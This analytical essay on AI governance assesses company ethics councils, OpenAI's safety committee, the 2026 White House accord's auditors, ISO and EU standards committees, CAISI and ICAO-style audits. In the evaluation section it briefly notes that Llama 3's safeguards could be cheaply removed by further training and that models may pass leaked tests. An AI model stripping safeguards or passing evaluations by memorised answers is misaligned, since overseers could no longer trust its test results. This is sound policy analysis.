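Google's 2019 council is the extreme case. On 26 March the company announced that eight outsiders would advise it on the ethics of AI, with four meetings planned that year. More than 2,000 employees then signed a petition against one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender rights and immigration, and another member resigned. Google cancelled the council on 4 April, before it had met, and could do so because the council existed only by the company's choice.

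OpenAI's safety committee has more formal power. OpenAI set it up in May 2024 with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left that September, and the committee became a body of directors led by Zico Kolter, a computer science professor, with the power to delay a model's release until safety concerns were resolved. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that the committee would sit under the non-profit parent and could require safety measures, including halting a release.

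Within one company, that is a 4 for authority on paper, a score the UN panel could never get. Independence is much weaker, because the committee's members are directors of the organisation whose products they review. An assessor would want evidence that the committee has delayed a release managers wanted. OpenAI could provide this by publishing the committee's decisions, with commercial secrets removed.

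### Auditors and board committees under the White House accord

In September 2026 the US government asked other companies for similar arrangements. Executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out its four layers:

- internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks
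- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and fixes problems
- an external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls independently
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that someone fixes the problems

This is a sensible division of labour, and it gives outsiders a regular role in work that developers have mostly done by themselves. But the accord creates no legal duty. It also names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own and could presumably avoid a strict auditor by hiring a more lenient one.

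Financial auditing had a similar weakness until Enron, a US energy company, collapsed in 2001 after its auditor had approved misleading accounts. Congress responded the next year with a law that made a board's audit committee responsible for hiring and paying the auditor, limited the other services an auditor could sell to the same client, and created a public board to inspect audit firms. AI auditors under the accord have no comparable inspector, and their independence depends on contracts that outsiders may never see.

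| | Google's council (2019) | OpenAI's committee | External auditor under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses its members | Google | OpenAI's board | The company under audit |
| Access to unpublished information | What Google chose to share | Yes, as directors | What the contract allows |
| Power to halt a release | No | Yes | No |
| Who can end the arrangement | Google | The board, within its agreement with the two states | The company |

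Most of the progress since the signing has been in setting deadlines. On 3 December, members of President Trump's AI task force met the companies, including SpaceX, the parent of xAI. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by the same day. These deadlines make the accord easier to check than it was in September. The order is odd, though, because the auditors may start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place.

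The accord doesn't depend entirely on the people who signed it. Jensen Huang signed for Nvidia. By mid-November VOA was describing him as the company's former chief executive, but Nvidia still took part in the December meeting. But a new chief executive could abandon the commitments without breaking any law.

No other American body is ready to take over if a company ignores its auditor. Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal policy. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), it will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Until some agency has the power to act on an auditor's findings, the auditors are advisers too, and an assessor should score them that way.

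By February, outsiders should be able to check whether each company has named its auditor, whether the auditor may publish its findings without the company's consent, and whether the company must give a reason if it dismisses the auditor early. The companies could also send the audit findings to the UN's scientific panel. The panel would then have some of the unpublished evidence it lacks, and people outside the company paying the auditor would read the findings.

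## Applying the test to standards bodies

A shared technical standard would give the auditors under the White House accord common requirements to check. But standards bodies can't make anyone follow their standards, so they score 1 for authority. As with advisers, an assessor has to ask whether a standards body does its own job well and whether another body can do the rest.

### From proposal to publication

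ISO and its electrotechnical counterpart, the IEC, have one member per country, usually the national standards institute. A new ISO standard typically takes about three years and goes through five stages.

- Proposal: two-thirds of the committee's members who vote must support the idea, and at least four or five must offer experts.
- Drafting: the experts write a text and revise it until the committee broadly agrees.
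- Enquiry: national institutes have 12 weeks to comment and vote. The draft passes if two-thirds of the committee's voting members support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
- Final vote: the institutes have eight weeks to accept or reject the finished text. ISO can skip this stage if the enquiry led to no technical changes.
- Publication: ISO and the national institutes sell the standard, and the committee reviews it at least every five years.

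Consensus at ISO doesn't mean unanimity. It means that nobody important to the subject keeps up a serious objection.

Employers usually pay for their experts' time and travel. A company with a product at stake can easily afford to send an engineer to three years of meetings, but a charity has to raise the money. Only the national institutes vote on the text, but the people who attend the meetings write it.

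If the length of tasks AI models can complete keeps doubling every four months, a committee that takes three years to publish a standard could begin when models can manage one-hour tasks and finish when they can manage 512-hour tasks.

### How a voluntary standard gains force

Companies follow many voluntary standards because legislators, customers or insurers press them to. Legislators can write a standard into law, as many American states have done with the safety code for lifts. A hospital can refuse to buy from suppliers without a certificate. Insurers can charge more to cover products that don't meet a standard, and American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories, founded in 1894, because it tested electrical equipment. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base technical regulations on international standards where suitable ones exist, so a standard can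 shape the law of a country that had little part in writing it.

The European Union has the most formal arrangement. Since 1985, it has limited many product laws to general safety requirements and left the technical details to harmonised standards. The European Commission asks the European standards bodies to write a standard, reviews the result and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the standard then has a presumption of conformity, meaning authorities assume its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A company may use another method, but it must then show that the method satisfies the law.

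The standards bodies can't start this process themselves. CEN-CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), a set of training slides from the two main European bodies, describes a Commission request as a precondition for a reference in the Official Journal.

In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law. The case was about stone that a builder had bought for a Dublin youth centre, where the floors later cracked. The ruling makes the European Commission responsible for monitoring how private organisations write these standards, although the Commission maintains that it can't interfere with the technical content.

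### The European committee's missed deadlines

CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and the IEC, set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in 2021. The European Commission asked it for standards on the AI Act's high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The dates in the timeline come from the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025) and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

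| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The Commission requested the standards by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | After the committee missed that deadline, the Commission set a new one, August 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure |
| July 2026 | They adopted the first standard, EN 18286, on quality management |
| October 2026 | EN 18286 gained legal effect, with the other standards still unfinished |

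Getting from the first request to one standard with legal effect, EN 18286, took 41 months. The AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems were originally due to begin on 2 August 2026, three weeks after CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard and ten weeks before companies could rely on it.

Legislators postponed those duties in a law that took effect on 27 July 2026. Duties for stand-alone systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, now begin on 2 December 2027, a delay of 16 months. Duties for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery and medical devices, begin on 2 August 2028, a delay of 12 months, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems*.

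Late standards were one cause of the postponement. In the recitals to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), legislators blamed late standards and slow preparations by national authorities for a heavier burden on companies than expected. Companies also lobbied for more time. IAPP's *European Commission misses deadline for AI Act guidance on high-risk systems* quotes Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, arguing that policymakers should give companies "the same breathing room they have afforded themselves". The Act might have been postponed even if the standards had been ready, but its opponents would have lost their best argument.

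The Commission originally proposed that the duties begin some months after it confirmed that standards were available, and no later than the 2027 and 2028 dates. Legislators chose fixed dates instead. This was safer, because the speed of a private committee no longer affects when the law starts to apply.

The size and difficulty of the task explain much of the delay. According to the committee's presentation to the Council, many of its experts had never drafted a standard. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith describes hundreds of participants from 35 countries and heated disputes over working methods. Smith writes in a separate post that some of the AI Act's requirements had no equivalent in existing international work, so the committee could not simply adopt ISO's standards.

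The shortcuts that CEN and CENELEC adopted in October 2025 let small groups finish the most delayed drafts and let a draft that did well at the enquiry stage skip the final vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments on a draft that skipped the vote would have to wait for the next version. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus.

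### What ISO/IEC 42001 tests

ISO and the IEC have had a joint committee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. Its best-known standard is ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, which describes a management system for organisations that develop or use AI. To conform, an organisation must assign responsibilities, assess risks and the effects of its systems on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. Independent certifiers can check that it does so. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained a certificate.

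An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an organisation follows a procedure, not that its products are safe. The standard sets no maximum error rate. Suppose two companies sell software that helps hospitals decide which patients to see first, and one accepts a 1% rate of dangerous errors while the other accepts 10%. Both could earn a certificate if they set their criteria, measured the errors and acted on the results as their own rules require.

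Good procedures can still improve results. Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash found in a 2005 study that American factories certified under ISO 14001, a similar standard for environmental management, reduced their pollution more than comparable uncertified factories did. Procedures also produce the records that inspectors need.

The Commission examined whether ISO/IEC 42001 could meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system and decided that it could not. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that the two systems differ fundamentally in their aims and in how they define risk. ISO management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines it by the probability and severity of harm. A product that injures people without affecting its maker's objectives could therefore be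 a small risk under the ISO definition and a large one under the Act.

EN 18286 fits the Act better, but it also concerns procedures. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) lists governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle among the standard's subjects. Under the Commission's checklist, harmonised standards should include reproducible tests and set requirements for the product instead of for the company's competence or resources. A quality management standard can hardly satisfy the second point, since it is about how a company works. The planned standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging will have to supply more of the product requirements.

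### No harmonised standard for frontier AI

None of these documents sets a limit on catastrophic risk. A frontier developer could apply SC 42's guidance on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, to biological weapons or loss of control. But the guidance lets the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, and it does not specify any dangerous capability that should stop a release.

The European committee isn't working on such a limit either. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's briefing. The committee also had little freedom to start work on its own. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that in September 2025 the committee's parent bodies postponed new proposals outside the Commission's request until the enquiries on the requested standards were complete.

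The EU relies on a voluntary code of practice for these models. Independent experts drafted it between September 2024 and July 2025, about a quarter of the time EN 18286 took to gain legal effect. It was quicker to write partly because national institutes did not have to vote on it. Its safety chapter covers the risks of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. But the code gives no presumption of conformity, and Meta refused to sign it.

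Writing a good standard for frontier models would be difficult even if one were requested. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024), a working paper for the research organisation RAND, sets out four properties that tests of general-purpose models should have.

- Internal validity: the result reflects the model and not a flaw in the test. Rewording a question can change a model's score substantially.
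- External validity: the result holds outside the test. Meta tested whether its Llama 3 model would comply with harmful requests, but users could cheaply remove the safeguards by training the model further.
- Reproducibility: another team gets the same result from the same data, code and conditions.
- Portability: other organisations can run the test on their own equipment.

A standard could specify sample sizes, statistical tests and how hard evaluators must try to draw out a dangerous ability, but Paskov and colleagues warn that a fixed standard could do harm. Test questions leak into training data, for example, so a model may pass because it has seen the answers. A company that used an outdated test would then have a certificate for a model nobody had properly examined.

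### The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The centre, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, writes voluntary guidelines but can't issue binding standards. It also tests models for abilities that threaten national security, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. It gets access to unreleased American models through voluntary agreements with developers. In February 2026 it began an initiative on standards for AI agents.

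CAISI also assesses foreign models. Prabhakar and colleagues cite its work among the independent assessments that placed leading Chinese systems three to eight months behind the best closed American models by mid-2026.

Unlike ISO, CAISI has staff who test frontier models, so its guidelines can draw on direct experience. But it scores 1 for authority, since a developer may decline to submit a model and may release one that did badly. Its independence is also doubtful, because the Commerce Department described it as the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Officials who promote an industry abroad while testing its products at home face some of the same conflict of interest as the US offshore drilling regulator did before Deepwater Horizon.

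### Cihon's argument and the objections

In *Standards for AI Governance*, a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, Peter Cihon argued that standards bodies know how to turn expert knowledge into detailed rules, that their standards spread around the world through trade and multinational companies, and that governments already accept them as legitimate. A new AI agency would need years to acquire these advantages. Cihon didn't claim that standards would achieve every aim of AI policy. He urged AI researchers to take part in setting them because he didn't expect market forces alone to produce the standards needed for safety.

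The argument about reach has held up well. The United States and China both belong to SC 42, but neither endorsed the Finnish and Norwegian call for an international institution. Companies in many countries have sought certificates under ISO/IEC 42001 without any treaty. However, the standards that have spread require the least of frontier developers. It is unclear whether the two governments would agree on a test that could stop a release.

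Standards bodies are weaker on expertise than they were in 2019. Their committees know a great deal about quality control and drafting, but most of the people who can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities work for AI companies, government institutes or small research groups such as METR. Without these people, a committee could write a clear and thorough standard that requires the wrong test.

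#### Industry influence

Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate AI standard-setting. In a January 2025 report, it had counted more than half of JTC 21's members as representatives of companies or consultancies. The Commission replied by citing a survey by the committee's own task group on inclusiveness, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half.

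An outsider can't tell which count is closer to the truth. The committee's online platform shows only which national institute appointed each expert, and its code of conduct limits what participants can reveal about one another's employers. The counts may differ partly because consultants can be classed as independent even if their clients are technology companies. Without employer information, outsiders also can't check how many frontier developers take part.

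The Commission also argues that companies should play a central role, because they have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. This is reasonable up to a point, since a committee with no engineers from AI companies might well demand tests that nobody can run. But a company also has an incentive to favor requirements it already meets.

Public-interest groups are represented on JTC 21. The consumer organisation ANEC has experts in all of the committee's working groups, the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the task group on inclusiveness, and a small-business organisation chairs the group responsible for risk management and quality management. The EU gives these bodies limited funding. The trade unions receive an average of €366,000 a year for their work on all standards, not only those on AI. Smaller drafting groups may add to this disadvantage, since ETUC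 reports that they would consist of experts who were already active, who are likely to be people whose employers can spare them.

#### Value judgements

Technical committees also make decisions that are not technical. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* points out that the standards bodies will have to make "broader discretionary choices" about protecting fundamental rights. Suppose a standard for hiring software allows an error rate up to five percentage points higher for one ethnic group than for another. Engineers can measure the gap, but their training doesn't equip them to judge whether five points is fair.

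The same problem would arise with frontier AI. A committee that sets the acceptable probability of a model helping someone build a biological weapon is choosing the tolerable loss, *T*, for everyone who might die. Legislators could instead set the limit in law and ask the committee only for a reliable way to measure the probability. The EU has done this only in part. The Commission checks whether a standard matches the law, and the European Parliament and member states can object afterwards, but the Act rarely gives a number to compare the standard with.

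Secrecy makes such judgements harder to defend. The public can't read the agendas or minutes of JTC 21, and the Commission argues that releasing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) records that the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, questioned whether the Commission could require more openness. She followed this with a formal request in November, which her office announced in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Publishing the names of the experts' employers would be an easy first step and would settle the argument about who dominates the committee.

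### Scoring the two committees

The table scores both committees on one task, writing safety standards for frontier models that could cause a catastrophe. The minimum for authority is 1 because governments can make a standard binding. The minimum for speed is 2, assuming another body can issue temporary rules while the committee works.

| Criterion | Minimum | SC 42 | JTC 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 3 | 3 on paper, 2 in practice | 1 |
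| Authority | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Resources | 3 | Not scorable | 1–2 |
| Independence | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Speed | 2 | 2 | 2 |

SC 42 can write standards on any aspect of AI but has not used that freedom to limit dangerous capabilities. JTC 21 scores 1 for mandate because the Commission's request leaves out general-purpose models. It would score 3 if judged only on high-risk systems, the task it was given. It has missed two deadlines, which suggests that it has too few experienced drafters even for that task. Nobody publishes how many hours experts give to SC 42, so its resources can't be scored. Companies pay many of the experts on both committees and hold most of the information about frontier models, but they don't appoint the committees' leaders, so both committees score 2 for independence.

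JTC 21's mandate would be the quickest to improve, because the Commission can change it with a new request. Independence would take longer, though public money for experts from universities and public-interest groups would help, as would access to government test results.

### How aviation audits its standards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, sets standards for civil aviation and, unlike ISO, also audits states against them. A state that can't or won't follow a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

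ICAO audits governments rather than airlines, examining eight elements of a state's safety oversight: its aviation law, detailed regulations, organisation, technical staff, guidance for inspectors, licensing, surveillance of the industry, and ability to resolve safety problems. The state answers several hundred questions and supplies evidence, and auditors can visit to check. Its score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer.

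An average like this could hide a critical weakness, so ICAO also has a separate warning. It can declare a "significant safety concern", whatever the state's overall score, if the state lets an airline operate without meeting minimum requirements and this creates an immediate risk. If the state doesn't fix the problem in time, ICAO publishes the warning.

Thailand received a safety warning from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) in 2015, after auditors found that its regulator had not properly checked airlines before certifying them. Japan and South Korea blocked new flights by Thai airlines, and in December the United States lowered Thailand's safety rating, which prevented Thai airlines from starting new services there. Thailand created a new regulator and put its airlines through certification again. ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017, but the United States did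 not restore the rating until 2025.

ICAO's audit finding on Thailand mattered because other states control their own airspace and don't have to recognise foreign certificates that fall short of ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO itself grounded no Thai aircraft and has no power to do so. The audit gave other states reliable information, and their own laws let them act on it.

An audit of a government's oversight can miss a fault in one aircraft, as the FAA's reliance on Boeing shows. The system also took decades to build. Governments founded ICAO in 1944, but its mandatory audits of all member states began only in 1999. AI would also be harder to keep out than an airline, because a country can turn away an aircraft at the border, but anyone with suitable computers can run a model that its developer has published for download. Import restrictions would work best against companies that sell access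 to models they keep on their own computers.

### The companion a standards body needs

A standards body can set rules and make verification easier by defining tests that different inspectors can repeat. It can't stop a release, respond to an accident or make a developer hand over a model. Microsoft has an interest in how strict the rules are, yet its *Global Governance* (2024) treats industry standards as only one of three layers, alongside domestic regulation and international governance.

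For frontier AI, a standards body should work alongside a regulator that can demand access to models, test them against the standard and keep unsafe ones off the market. The regulator also needs the power to issue temporary rules when a standard is late or out of date. The AI Act gives the European Commission a version of this power for high-risk systems by letting it write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. But in February 2026 the Commission told the European Ombudsman that it had no plans to do so and might issue guidance instead. If a regulator never uses such a power, the standards committee still controls the timetable.

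Someone also has to keep the tests up to date. Paskov and colleagues propose a taskforce of independent researchers within the institutions that the AI Act created, possibly as part of the Act's scientific panel. The taskforce could replace a test as soon as its questions leaked, while the standard, which takes longer to revise, would specify how evaluators should choose samples, report results and protect confidential data.

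The EU and the United States each have part of this arrangement. The EU AI Office can order a dangerous model off the market but has no harmonised standard to judge it by. In the United States, CAISI has testers and guidelines, but it has no power to act on what its testers find. If the Commission requested a standard for frontier models in January 2027 and the work took as long as EN 18286 did, the standard would gain legal effect in June 2030. Until then, the AI Office would have to rely on the code of practice and its own tests.
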